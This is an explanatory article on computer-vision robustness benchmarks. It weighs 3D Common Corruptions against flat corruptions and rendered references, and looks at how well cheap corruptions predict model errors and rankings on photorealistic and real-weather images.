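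For the three video corruptions, Kar and colleagues use the same moving camera to make a short video from one picture. They compress the video heavily for two of the corruptions and damage its transmitted data for the third, then keep a single frame as the test image.

### Where the cheap methods use a renderer

The corruptions that need a mesh require rendering. To change the lighting, Kar and colleagues place new lamps in the scene's mesh and use Blender to compute the light from those lamps. The flash corruption puts a lamp at the camera, the shadow corruption puts one at a random point outside the camera's view, and a third corruption adds several lamps of different brightness.

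Blender also renders new views when the camera rolls, pitches or changes its field of view. For occlusion, the software looks for viewpoints from which one object hides part of another, and measures how much is hidden:

$$\text{occlusion ratio} = \frac{\text{hidden pixels of the object}}{\text{hidden pixels} + \text{visible pixels}}$$

Kar and colleagues tested occlusion by rendering views from Replica, a set of detailed digital copies of real rooms, whereas a flat test would paste blank patches over the picture at random. One segmentation model's score for a fridge stayed about the same until half the fridge was hidden, while its score for a couch fell steadily. This test needs a mesh with every object named, so it has the same labelling costs as any rendered set.

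Cheaper corruption methods can also be applied to rendered images. 3DB's *threedb.controls.blender.imagenet_c* module applies ImageNet-C's 2D filters to finished Blender images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields*, tested networks that learn a 3D scene from several pictures and generate new views of it. They rendered eight synthetic objects with exact depth maps, then added fog and focus blur as 3DCC does, instead of simulating them in Blender.

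### Matching the severity levels

A comparison of flat and depth-based blur makes sense only if both damage the picture to a similar degree. Kar and colleagues matched their levels to 2D Common Corruptions (2DCC) using structural similarity, or SSIM. For a small window in the clean picture $x$ and the same window in the corrupted picture $y$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + k_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + k_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+k_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+k_2)}$$

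The $\mu$ terms are average brightnesses, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances within the window, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows.

For corruptions in both sets, such as motion blur, Kar and colleagues adjusted each severity level so that its average SSIM over all images matched that of the same level in 2DCC. For corruptions with no counterpart in 2DCC, they chose increasingly strong levels within a similar SSIM range. For changes of view, occlusion and scale, they varied settings such as the roll angle smoothly instead of defining five levels.

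Equal averages can hide very different pictures. Take the fog from the earlier example, and suppose half the picture shows surfaces at 5 m and the other half surfaces at 20 m. If only the loss of contrast counts, and the constants are negligible, a window with transmission $t$ scores

$$\frac{2t}{1+t^2}$$

which gives 0.89 for the near half and 0.27 for the far half, an average of 0.58. A flat fog with the same average keeps 32% of the contrast everywhere, compared with 61% in the near half and 14% in the far half of the depth-based picture. A classifier asked to name a nearby car would find the depth-based fog easier, and one asked to name a distant lorry would find it harder, although both pictures are at the same severity level.

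### How much the two sets overlap

Depth-based corruptions are worth the extra work only if they cause different failures from flat ones. Kar and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts surface normals. For each corruption, they measured the L1 error between the network's predictions for the corrupted and clean images. They then calculated how strongly these errors correlate for each pair in a selection of flat and depth-based corruptions.

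| Pairs of corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Both from 2DCC | 0.32 |
| Both from 3DCC | 0.28 |
| One from each | 0.30 |

Kar and colleagues conclude that 3DCC is diverse and does not overlap significantly with 2DCC. But the differences are very small, and a different selection of corruptions could easily change them. For example, a set that contains several similar kinds of noise will have a higher average.

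The figure for mixed pairs is midway between the other two, so a flat corruption and a depth-based one are about as different as two flat ones. The correlations suggest that 3DCC adds new kinds of difficulty, but they don't show that it exposes a separate class of failures.

The training results from the same work are more informative. Kar and colleagues further trained a network that predicts surface normals, using corrupted images. The table gives the network's L1 error multiplied by 100, averaged over each set.

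| Corruptions in the extra training | Error on 2DCC | Error on 3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.43 | 6.13 |
| 2DCC | 5.78 | 5.94 |
| 2DCC and 3D corruptions | 5.32 | 5.42 |

Training on flat corruptions reduced the error by 10% on 2DCC but only 3% on 3DCC. Adding focus blur, camera motion and lighting changes based on 3D information reduced the remaining error by 8% on 2DCC and 9% on 3DCC. So training on flat corruptions helps much less with 3D ones, while adding 3D corruptions seems to help with both. Greater variety in the training images might explain part of the gain from adding 3D corruptions.

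When choosing between models, it matters most whether both sets rank them in the same order. Kar and colleagues also applied their corruptions to ImageNet, and they list the result as part of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. The general trends there resemble those on ImageNet-C, but some gaps between models change. A network trained with the ANT method beats one trained with AugMix on ImageNet-C's flat corruptions, but the two perform about equally on 3DCC. A researcher who used only ImageNet-C would therefore overestimate ANT's advantage.

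### The price of one test set

Using depth adds little computing time. On a V100 graphics card, Kar and colleagues took 0.87 seconds to apply depth-of-field blur to 128 images of 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 0.54 seconds for flat defocus blur, or about 7 milliseconds per image instead of 4.

Their main test set applies 14 corruptions at five levels to 16,000 Taskonomy images:

$$16{,}000 \times 14 \times 5 = 1{,}120{,}000$$

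The whole set would take 2.1 GPU-hours at the speed of depth-of-field blur. The table compares this with the rendering costs estimated earlier, using a rental price of $4.10 per GPU-hour and Hypersim's average of $0.67 per image.

| Method for 1.12 million images | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat defocus blur | 1.3 GPU-hours | About 5 dollars |
| Depth-of-field blur from 3DCC | 2.1 GPU-hours | About 9 dollars |
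| Game engine at one second per image | 311 GPU-hours | About 1,300 dollars |
| Path tracing at Hypersim's average | 29 million vCPU-hours | About 750,000 dollars |

The comparison between 9 and 750,000 dollars is rough, partly because the images differ in size. A Hypersim image has almost 16 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 image. If blurring time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the cheap set would take about 33 GPU-hours at Hypersim's size. The time could grow faster, because a blur 6 pixels wide in the small image would be about 27 pixels wide in the large one. A simple filter that reads every pixel inside the blur circle would do about 250 times as much work, which would take roughly 520 GPU-hours and cost about 2,100 dollars. Path tracing would still cost about 350 times as much.

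The other corruptions also take different amounts of time. Fog needs only a short calculation per pixel. Motion blur requires several views and inpainting, and lighting changes require Blender, although software can compute the lighting once and store it. If the average corruption took one second of GPU time per image, the set would cost as much as the game-engine version. Corruptions are therefore reliably cheaper than Hypersim's kind of rendering, but they may not be cheaper than a fast game engine. They would save at most about $1,300 over the game engine, which is little compared with the cost of building scenes.

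The cheaper method also requires 16,000 images with depth data. Taskonomy already provided these, so the cost excludes them. For ordinary photographs, a network can estimate the depth. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers segmentation and object detection, describes 3DCC as using synthetic depth where real depth is not readily available.

If a researcher had to render the originals, they would cost 10,720 dollars at Hypersim's price. Using cheap corruptions for the rest would still save about 98.6% of the cost of rendering every version, because each original yields 70 corrupted images. The saving shrinks when each original yields fewer images. Someone who renders a clean kitchen and needs only one foggy copy would save about half.

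## How are photorealistic images used to judge a cheaper corruption?

A cheaper corruption is useful only if it leads researchers to the same conclusions as the photorealistic images it replaces. To check this, researchers make a small number of photorealistic reference images, apply the corruption to the same scenes, and compare the two versions. They can compare them by eye or run a vision model on both to see whether it makes similar mistakes. Kar and colleagues did both for focus blur, with 200 images.

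### The After Effects comparison

The images came from Hypersim. Kar and colleagues made versions with either the near or the far part of the room in focus, once with the layered blur from 3DCC and once with Adobe After Effects. The two sets of results looked similar to them.

They then ran a surface-normal prediction network on both versions of each image and measured its L1 error under 3DCC's blur and under After Effects' blur. If both kinds of blur cause the same difficulties, an image with a high error in one version should also have a high error in the other. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.80.

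That number is hard to judge alone, because some images may be difficult under any corruption. Kar and colleagues therefore made the same comparison with two flat corruptions from 2DCC: defocus blur, chosen as the one most like the After Effects blur, and shot noise, a random grain chosen as an arbitrary control. They report that both had significantly lower correlations with After Effects. If the correlations came from separate sets of 200 images, a flat corruption's correlation would have to be below about 0.72 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. Here they come from the same images, so a smaller gap could be enough.

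The flat corruptions show that knowing which part of the room is in focus helps, but they do not test the details of 3DCC's method. A cruder filter could use the depth map to split the picture into two layers and blur only one of them, evenly. If its errors also had a correlation of about 0.80 with those from After Effects, 3DCC's more careful calculation of blur in many layers would have added little.

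### The quality of the reference

After Effects edits and combines finished pictures. Kar and colleagues mention Hypersim's high-resolution depth maps in explaining their choice of images, which suggests that the program blurred each finished image according to its depth map. After Effects can also blur flat layers by their distance from a virtual camera, and ProVideo Coalition, a trade website for video production, writes that the first version of this feature had very poor quality. The program's reputation is therefore weak evidence that a particular blur is realistic. With either feature, the reference is a rendered image with a filter that takes more computation, and the room is not rendered again with light passing through a simulated lens.

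Two filters that start from the same picture and the same depth map can make the same mistakes. Three examples show how both could differ from a real lens:

- **Mirrors.** A mirror hangs 2 m from the camera and reflects a kettle that stands 1 m in front of it. A lens has to focus at 3 m to make the reflected kettle sharp, because the light travels that far. The depth map gives 2 m, the distance to the glass.
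- **Bright lamps.** A distant lamp fills one pixel and is 20 times as bright as the brightest white that an ordinary image file can store. A lens that spreads this light over a disc 6 pixels wide, or about 28 pixels in area, produces a clearly visible disc at about 70% of white. A filter that starts from the ordinary file finds a single white pixel and spreads it to less than 4% of white. Files that keep the full range of brightness avoid this error.
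- **Flat walls.** Kar and colleagues call Hypersim's labels z-depth, which normally means distance along the viewing axis, but Hypersim stores the straight-line distance to the camera. If they used the values without converting them, both methods would treat the ends of a flat wall as farther away than its middle and blur them differently.

Comparing the two filters cannot reveal such errors, because both versions contain them. A simple depth-based filter also leaves out the lopsided blur and coloured fringes that real lenses produce, especially near the corners of the picture.

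On their project page, Kar and colleagues write that because the problems 3DCC exposes correlate with those from photorealistic synthesis, 3DCC can serve as a test bed for real-world corruptions, especially those that depend on the shape of the scene. This conclusion also assumes that blur from After Effects causes the same errors as blur from a lens, and that 3DCC's fog, motion blur and lighting are about as accurate as its focus blur, the only effect the comparison covered. The paper's own description of 3DCC as an imperfect but useful approximation fits the evidence better.

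### What a correlation of 0.80 means

With $a_i$ for the error on image $i$ under the cheap corruption, $b_i$ for the error on the reference version, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\;\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Multiplying every error on the cheaper corruption by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves $r$ unchanged. The invented errors below show why this matters.

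| Image | Error under the cheap corruption | Error on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Bedroom | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Hallway | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Bathroom | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the average error is 0.05 with the cheaper corruption and 0.10 with the photorealistic images. A researcher could therefore use the cheaper corruption to find the hardest rooms, but an engineer who rejects any model with an average error above 0.07 would wrongly accept the model.

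A correlation of 0.80 also leaves considerable scatter. If the two sets of errors follow bell curves, the chance that two randomly chosen images come in the same order under both corruptions is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.80$ this is about 80%, compared with 50% for unrelated errors, so about one pair in five would be in the wrong order. The match is therefore much better for overall trends than for finding the images on which a model fails worst.

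The figure comes from one network, and the sample size adds some uncertainty. With 200 independent images, a 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.84. However, Hypersim has many views of each room, and views of the same room tend to be similarly difficult. If the 200 images were chosen at random from all 77,400, they would come from about 160 of the 461 scenes, so the interval would widen only slightly. If they all came from a few rooms and carried only as much information as 50 independent images, the interval would run from 0.67 to 0.88.

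### Difficult rooms raise the correlation

Both versions show the same room, and some rooms are hard for the network even when everything is sharp. A glass table or a patterned carpet can cause a large error before anyone adds blur. To see how much this could contribute, split each error into the error $h_i$ on the sharp image and the extra error from the corruption:

$$a_i = h_i + u_i, \qquad b_i = h_i + w_i$$

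Here $u_i$ is the extra error from the cheap blur and $w_i$ the extra error from the reference blur. If these have nothing to do with each other or with $h_i$, but vary by the same amount, the correlation is still

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the sharp-image error and the extra error. When the sharp-image error varies twice as much as the extra error, $r = 4/(4+1) = 0.80$. Two completely unrelated kinds of blur could therefore produce the published figure.

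The comparison with flat corruptions is meant to rule this out, since those errors come from the same rooms. It does so only in part, because a corruption's strength also affects the correlation. Keep the same numbers for the reference blur, and let the extra error from shot noise vary four times as much as the extra error from blur. With $\sigma_n$ for that larger spread, and $\sigma_w$ for the spread from the reference blur, the correlation between the noise and the reference becomes

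$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_h^2+\sigma_w^2)(\sigma_h^2+\sigma_n^2)}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{5 \times 20}} = 0.40$$

In this example, neither the simple blur nor the noise resembles the reference, but the blur has a correlation of 0.80 and the noise has a correlation of 0.40. The noise has a lower correlation only because of its strength.

This is an extreme case, and 3DCC's blur very probably resembles After Effects' blur to some extent, since both keep the same part of the room sharp. Researchers could measure how closely with a small change to the analysis: run the network on the sharp images too, subtract those errors from the errors on the blurred images, and correlate only the differences. In the invented example, the correlation would drop from 0.80 to zero.

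### Do the corruptions rank models correctly?

Many people use a robustness test to choose between models, so they care more about how it ranks the models than how it ranks the images. Kar and colleagues tested seven networks that predict surface normals on 2DCC, 3DCC and the After Effects images. They published the errors to show the benefit of training with 3D corruptions, but the same errors can also show whether 2DCC and 3DCC rank the models as the After Effects images do. The table gives L1 errors multiplied by 100.

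| Network | 2DCC | 3DCC | After Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet trained on Taskonomy | 8.15 | 7.08 | 12.86 |
| DPT trained on Taskonomy | 7.47 | 6.89 | 12.39 |
| Network trained on OASIS | 15.31 | 15.11 | 16.85 |
| DPT trained on Omnidata | 6.43 | 6.13 | 7.84 |
| The same, with 2DCC training | 5.78 | 5.94 | 6.50 |
| The same, with 2DCC and 3D training | 5.32 | 5.42 | 4.94 |
| The same, with cross-task training as well | 5.29 | 5.35 | 5.47 |

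UNet is an older design, and DPT is a newer one based on transformers. OASIS is a collection of varied photographs from the web, and Omnidata is a mixture of several datasets. Cross-task training pushes a network to make consistent predictions across different tasks, such as depth and surface normals.

2DCC and 3DCC put the seven networks in the same order. The After Effects images give almost the same order, except that the top two networks change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement. With $g$ for the difference between a network's two ranks and $n$ for the number of networks, it is

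$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum g^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.96$$

The result is 0.96 for both 2DCC and 3DCC. Using depth makes the errors on individual images more like those from After Effects, but here it doesn't improve the ranking of models.

The sizes of the errors support the same conclusion. Across the seven networks, the ordinary correlation with After Effects errors is 0.89 for 2DCC and 0.83 for 3DCC. The network trained on OASIS has much higher errors than the others on both 2DCC and 3DCC, and excluding it raises the correlations to 0.99 and 0.98.

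These results support only limited conclusions because the 2DCC and 3DCC scores come from Taskonomy images, while the After Effects scores come from Hypersim. For a network trained on Taskonomy, the kinds of rooms are familiar in the first two columns and unfamiliar in the third, which may explain why its error nearly doubles there. The 3DCC score is also an average over many corruptions, of which only near and far focus correspond to the After Effects blur. Isolating the effect of the blur would require the same images in all three columns and only focus blur in the 3DCC column.

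Someone who used 3DCC to choose between the two networks that swap ranks would pick the one that does worse on the After Effects reference images. Adding cross-task training lowers the error by about 1% on 3DCC but raises it by about 11% on the reference images. However, the 3DCC gap is small enough to call a tie, and with only 200 reference images, the larger gap could be partly due to chance.

Training results give somewhat better evidence that the two kinds of focus blur are alike. Adding 3D corruptions to a network already trained on 2DCC reduced its error on the After Effects images by 24%, from 6.50 to 4.94, compared with only 9% on 3DCC itself. A gain this large would be surprising if 3DCC's blur had little in common with the After Effects blur. But the extra training also included camera motion and new lighting, and Kar and colleagues do not report how much of the gain comes from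 focus blur alone.

### Using estimated depth

Most photographs have no depth map, so applying 3DCC to them requires estimating one, which adds a further approximation. Kar and colleagues tested this approximation on 1,280 images of Replica's digital rooms. They made each corrupted image twice, once with the true depth and once with depth from MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single picture and had no extra training on Replica. The surface-normal network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

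That figure is the average of three very different results:

| Corruption | Correlation between true and estimated depth |
|---|---|
| Near focus | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.78 |
| Far focus | 0.69 |

Near focus works best, perhaps because depth estimators tend to make smaller errors, in metres, on close surfaces. An error of a few centimetres on a near counter changes little, but one of half a metre at the far end of a room can put the wrong cupboard in focus. A test set built from ordinary photographs should therefore be more reliable for near focus than for far focus.

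Some depth errors distort simulated fog less than others. If an estimator doubles every distance, the effect is the same as doubling the fog's density, because only the product $\beta d$ enters the formula. With $\beta$ at 0.1 per metre, a surface 5 m away would keep 37% of its contrast instead of 61%. The picture would have the wrong severity level, but the fog would still thicken correctly with distance. An error that places a chair behind the wall is worse, because it puts neighbouring surfaces in the wrong order.

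The two tests do not combine as well as their similar correlations suggest. For a corruption of ordinary photographs, the important comparison is between blur made with estimated depth and a photorealistic reference. Kar and colleagues measured the agreement between estimated and true depth, and between true depth and After Effects, but not between estimated depth and After Effects. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two known correlations, the missing one must lie between

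$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For 0.79 and 0.80, the range is from 0.26 to almost 1. If the two approximations cause unrelated errors, the midpoint, 0.63, is a reasonable guess. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two tests used different images and the one with estimated depth also included fog. A third test, comparing After Effects with estimated depth on the same images, would settle the question.

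The predicted-depth test has the same weakness as the After Effects one. Both versions show the same room, so some of the agreement comes from rooms that are difficult regardless of the corruption. The comparison with true depth also tests only the depth map, because any flaw in 3DCC's own blur or fog appears in both versions and leaves the correlation high.

### When the reference is rain

Rain is harder to imitate than focus blur, because each drop bends light from a wide area around it. A drop's correct colour therefore depends partly on surroundings outside the picture, which a single photograph does not show.

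*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) handles this by estimating the surroundings from the photograph. To check the estimate, the researchers also rendered rain with the true illumination. The estimated surroundings differed from the true ones, but the rain looked similar. Like the test with After Effects, this compares a simpler step with a more exact one, but the researchers judged the result by appearance instead of by a model's errors. A viewer may miss a small change in the brightness of the drops that affects a network, or notice one that doesn't.

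The method takes rainfall in millimetres per hour as its input. Earlier methods added an arbitrary amount of rain, so their severity levels did not correspond to any particular weather. With physical units, a researcher can report that a detector begins to fail at, say, 50 mm per hour, and others can compare that figure with local weather records. Severity levels based on SSIM, such as those in 3DCC, cannot be compared with weather records in this way.

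The researchers also asked 35 people aged 19 to 46 to rate the rain, showing them six images for each method in random order. The images included real photographs and pictures from three earlier sets of artificial rain.

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), a later study in the same line of research, added a competing method: a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns from example photographs how to turn a dry scene into a rainy one. People rated how much they agreed that the rain in an image looked realistic, and the study converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

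| Source of the rain | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.77 |
| GAN | 0.68 |
| GAN with physically based rain added | 0.52 |
| Physically based rendering | 0.44 |
| Three earlier methods | 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08 |

People rated physically based rain higher than the earlier methods, but only at 57% of the rating for real photographs. They rated the GAN's images at 88%, even though these contain physical and geometrical errors.

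A follow-up survey of the same people helps to explain this. In real photographs, they relied mainly on falling rain and wet surfaces to judge whether the rain looked real. The GAN was very good at making surfaces look wet but failed to show falling rain, so the wet surfaces apparently made up for the missing drops.

These ratings complicate the use of photorealistic images as a standard. An image can follow the physics closely in one respect but look unconvincing because it leaves out another, or look right but be wrong in ways that affect a model. The falling drops are probably more important than the wet road for a network that tracks movement between video frames, while reflections in the wet asphalt may matter more for one that labels the road surface. Neither the GAN nor the physically based method would be a suitable reference for both networks.

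For benchmarks, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* recommends combining the two, because researchers can then set any amount of rain, though with what it calls slightly lower realism. The combination's rating is 0.16 below that of the GAN alone, but a test with several severity levels needs control over the amount of rain.

### A stronger test

A researcher could get a better reference for focus blur by rendering the same room twice, once with everything in focus and once through a simulated lens. The researcher would then use the renderer's depth map to apply the blur that takes less compute to the sharp image. All three images would share a camera position and surface normals, so any difference in a model's error would come from the blur or from grain.

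The tools for this already exist. 3DB can add the flat filters to Blender images, and Blender itself can simulate a lens or a room full of fog. Wang and colleagues came close to such a test when they added depth-based fog and focus blur to their rendered objects. They had the original Blender files, so they could have rendered the same objects through simulated fog to get a reference for every image.

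The two versions would need identical lens settings, because a comparison of error sizes would mean little if one version had more blur than the other. The severity levels in 3DCC do not correspond to any particular lens, so the researcher should choose a focal length, a lens opening and a focus distance, and use them in both the renderer and the formula for the blur circle.

The scenes for testing fog also need to be chosen carefully, because the formula in 3DCC assumes that fog has the same brightness everywhere. This is roughly true outdoors on an overcast day. But at night, fog glows around a street lamp and is dark elsewhere, and sunlight from a window can form a bright beam in a steamy kitchen. A renderer that simulates scattered light reproduces these patterns, but the formula can't. A good test would include both evenly and unevenly lit fog to find out where the formula is safe to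 use.

The score should also depend on the size of the errors. Lin's concordance coefficient is one suitable measure. It uses the standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$ of the two sets of errors as well as their averages:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_a s_b}{s_a^2 + s_b^2 + (\bar a - \bar b)^2}$$

It equals 1 only if every error under the cheaper corruption matches its reference error exactly. It is 0.4 for the four invented rooms, where the ordinary correlation was 1. Subtracting the error on the sharp image from each error before computing it would also remove most of the effect of difficult rooms.

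Even a perfect low-compute method would score slightly below 1, because a path-traced reference contains random grain. Rendering some of the blurred rooms a second time with new random paths would show how closely two reference renders of the same room match. If a low-compute blur matches the reference equally well, improving it further would not raise its score.

Finally, the test should cover many models. Seven were too few to separate 2DCC from 3DCC, since each produced a ranking that differed from the reference by a single swap. A set of 30 or 40 models, including several of similar quality, would contain many close pairs that the approximate corruptions could put in the wrong order. Comparing each model's average extra error under the approximate blur and the reference blur would also show whether one type of model does well on the first but badly on the second.

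Such a test would be affordable, at roughly 3,800 dollars, or about half a percent of the estimated 750,000 dollars for rendering the whole of 3DCC's main test set. At the average price that Roberts and colleagues paid for Hypersim's images, 200 sharp renderings would cost about 134 dollars. Rendering each view at two other focus settings would add 400 images, which would cost about 1,070 dollars if they needed four times as many samples to keep the grain down. Taking each view from a different room would require 200 scenes at about 13 dollars each, or 2,600 dollars. Nobody would have to label objects by hand, because a test of surface normals only needs the geometry.

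## Do the results hold on real photographs?

A model can fail on a rendered image because of the condition under test or because the image is rendered. For example, a model may fail to recognise a pineapple rendered from above because the view is unusual, or because the rendered skin looks a little like plastic. Researchers call the difference between a model's behaviour on rendered images and on photographs the sim-to-real gap. Comparing a score on ordinary photographs with a score on unusual renderings measures this gap and the effect of the condition together.

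### One drop with two causes

*PUG* reports that ResNet-50 scores 81.5% on ImageNet's photographs and 38.1% on rendered objects with the camera turned to various angles. The published table omits results for rendered objects in ordinary conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the 43.4-point drop comes from turning the camera.

The 38.1% is an average over six camera angles, one of which is zero. With $r$ for the accuracy at zero and $q$ for the average accuracy at the other five angles,

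$$\frac{r + 5q}{6} = 38.1$$

Every row of this table fits the published score, although the values of $r$ are invented.

| Accuracy at zero, $r$ | Accuracy at other angles, $q$ | Loss from photograph to rendering | Loss from turning the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38.1 | 38.1 | 43.4 | 0 |
| 50.0 | 35.7 | 31.5 | 14.3 |
| 65.0 | 32.7 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
| 80.0 | 29.7 | 1.5 | 50.3 |

The drop in accuracy from photographs to renderings also reflects differences other than the look of the image. The rendered set has 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may be easier or harder than the rest. The objects stand on a salt flat, and some of the 3D models are poor.

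The missing baseline is easy to recover because a file released with the images lists each image's settings. A researcher can select the images of objects on the salt flat with the camera angle at zero, score the model on those, and compare its scores at other angles.

### Comparing drops within the rendered set

Leinberger's thesis includes such a baseline. DINOv2-L scores 81.1% on ImageNet's photographs, 43.8% on rendered objects seen from the front and 18.1% on the same objects seen from above. Accuracy therefore falls 37.3 points from photographs to front-view renderings, and only the further drop of 25.7 points, from the front view to the overhead view, reflects the change in viewpoint.

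The choice of objects probably explains part of the 37.3 points. Averaged over all models and conditions, the networks name the rendered pianos correctly 62.8% of the time, the buses 0.8% and the cabinets 0.1%. The same renderer produced all of these images, so a general rendered look can't account for the difference. Each category has only three 3D models, so a few odd-looking buses are enough to ruin that category's score.

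Comparing two renderings cancels whatever affects both of them equally, such as a poor 3D model. It doesn't prove that the overhead view would cost 25.7 points on photographs. There are at least three reasonable ways to carry the result over to a model that starts at 81.1%:

- Subtracting the same number of points gives 55.4%.
- Keeping the same share of the right answers, 41%, gives 33.5%.
- Reducing the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, by the same factor gives 54.9%.

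These predictions differ by more than 20 points, and the renderings alone can't decide between them.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 18.8% to 1.9% in the overhead view. It loses 16.9 points, fewer than DINOv2-L, but that is 90% of its correct answers, compared with 59% for DINOv2-L. A model with low baseline accuracy on rendered images can look robust because it has few points to lose.

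### Three kinds of transfer

A rendered test can be right about some things and wrong about others. The accuracies below are invented.

| Model | Photographs in fog | Photographs from above | Renderings in fog | Renderings from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Scores on rendered images are 10 to 40 points lower than on photographs, so the absolute scores do not transfer. The ranking of the models does transfer, because A beats B everywhere. The ranking of failure causes does not, because the overhead view is harder than fog in photographs, while fog is harder in renderings.

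The evidence needed depends on the claim. To check absolute scores, a researcher has to test a model on photographs and renderings of the same things. To check how models rank, the researcher has to test many of them, but the photographs and renderings can show different objects. To check how causes of failure rank, the researcher needs both sets of images to contain the same conditions at comparable strength. The ranking of models is enough for an engineer choosing between two networks, but certifying that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians requires the absolute scores.

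### Rendered objects and ObjectNet

Leinberger's results bear on the first two claims. He tested 28 model configurations on his two rendered sets and on 13 existing test sets. The average accuracy on his main set is 21.4%, almost the same as the 21.8% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in odd positions. Individual networks show larger differences, so the similar averages may not mean that absolute scores transfer.

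| Network | ObjectNet photographs | Leinberger's main set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| ViT-L | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| CLIP-L | 32.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| DINOv3-B | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| DINOv3-L | 35.0% | 38.3% |

Across the nine networks that the thesis compares in detail, the average difference is 4.8 points and the largest is 15.9. The two sets contain different objects in different conditions, so their averages match partly by luck.

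The evidence for model rankings is better. The next table gives Spearman rank correlations between Leinberger's sets and some of the other sets. Leinberger's main set varies viewpoint, material, background, light and fog. The plastic set gives every object a uniform colour.

| Test set | Contents | Main set | Plastic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG's ImageNet set | Rendered objects | 0.893 | 0.871 |
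| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 0.882 | 0.898 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Small, low-resolution photographs | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.839 | 0.901 |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in odd positions | 0.831 | 0.941 |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with flat corruptions | 0.653 | 0.485 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 0.596 | 0.692 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected ordinary photographs | 0.594 | 0.786 |

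Choosing a network by its score on the renderings would therefore usually work well for ObjectNet, and less well for ordinary photographs. According to Leinberger, results on his test set agree with those on strongly shifted test sets, and agree less with those on sets close to ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet is an exception, because he counts it as close to ImageNet but its correlations are as high as those of the shifted sets.

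Treating the 28 configurations as independent gives 95% intervals for the main set of about 0.66 to 0.92 for ObjectNet and 0.28 to 0.80 for ImageNet. The real uncertainty is greater because several configurations are the same network before and after further training.

A single network can also change the result noticeably. For the nine networks compared in detail, the rank correlation between the main set and ObjectNet rises from 0.77 to 0.90 when DINOv3-B is left out. DINOv3-B's accuracy falls from 79.2% on ImageNet to 53.8% on ImageNet-V2, while DINOv3-L loses only about ten points, so DINOv3-B may have been run incorrectly in the thesis.

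The low correlations for ImageNet-C are probably misleading. DINOv3-L scores 96.2% on ImageNet-C but only 83.3% on clean ImageNet photographs, although ImageNet-C consists of the same photographs with corruptions added. When Leinberger searches for the photographs most similar to a clean ImageNet photograph, he excludes that photograph, but he applies no such filter for the other test sets. The closest match for a corrupted photograph may therefore be its own clean original, which has the correct label. If so, the scores measure how well a network matches a corrupted photograph to its original, and the correlations are weak evidence of whether flat corruptions rank models as renderings do.

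### Flat corruptions and real weather

A more direct approach is to compare filter-based corruptions with real bad weather, without a rendered reference. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for segmentation in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in typical weather. For the artificial test, they applied the 15 filters of 2DCC to Cityscapes' validation images at severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

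They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, from the old UNet to the recent InternImage. The table gives the ordinary correlation between the networks' scores on the filtered and real images. The intervals are rough 95% ranges, calculated as if the 26 combinations were independent.

| Filter | Real photographs | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
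| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

They also recorded each network's worst score across the 15 filters, which they report correlated slightly more strongly with the ACDC score than the mean did. When they used two other accuracy measures instead of intersection over union, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.86.

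Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the filters are a reliable proxy, and that researchers need not photograph the real conditions. Their evidence supports this for a rough ranking of networks across mixed weather, but not for fog or night alone, as they acknowledge in discussing those results. A team choosing a network for a foggy port would therefore learn very little from the fog filter.

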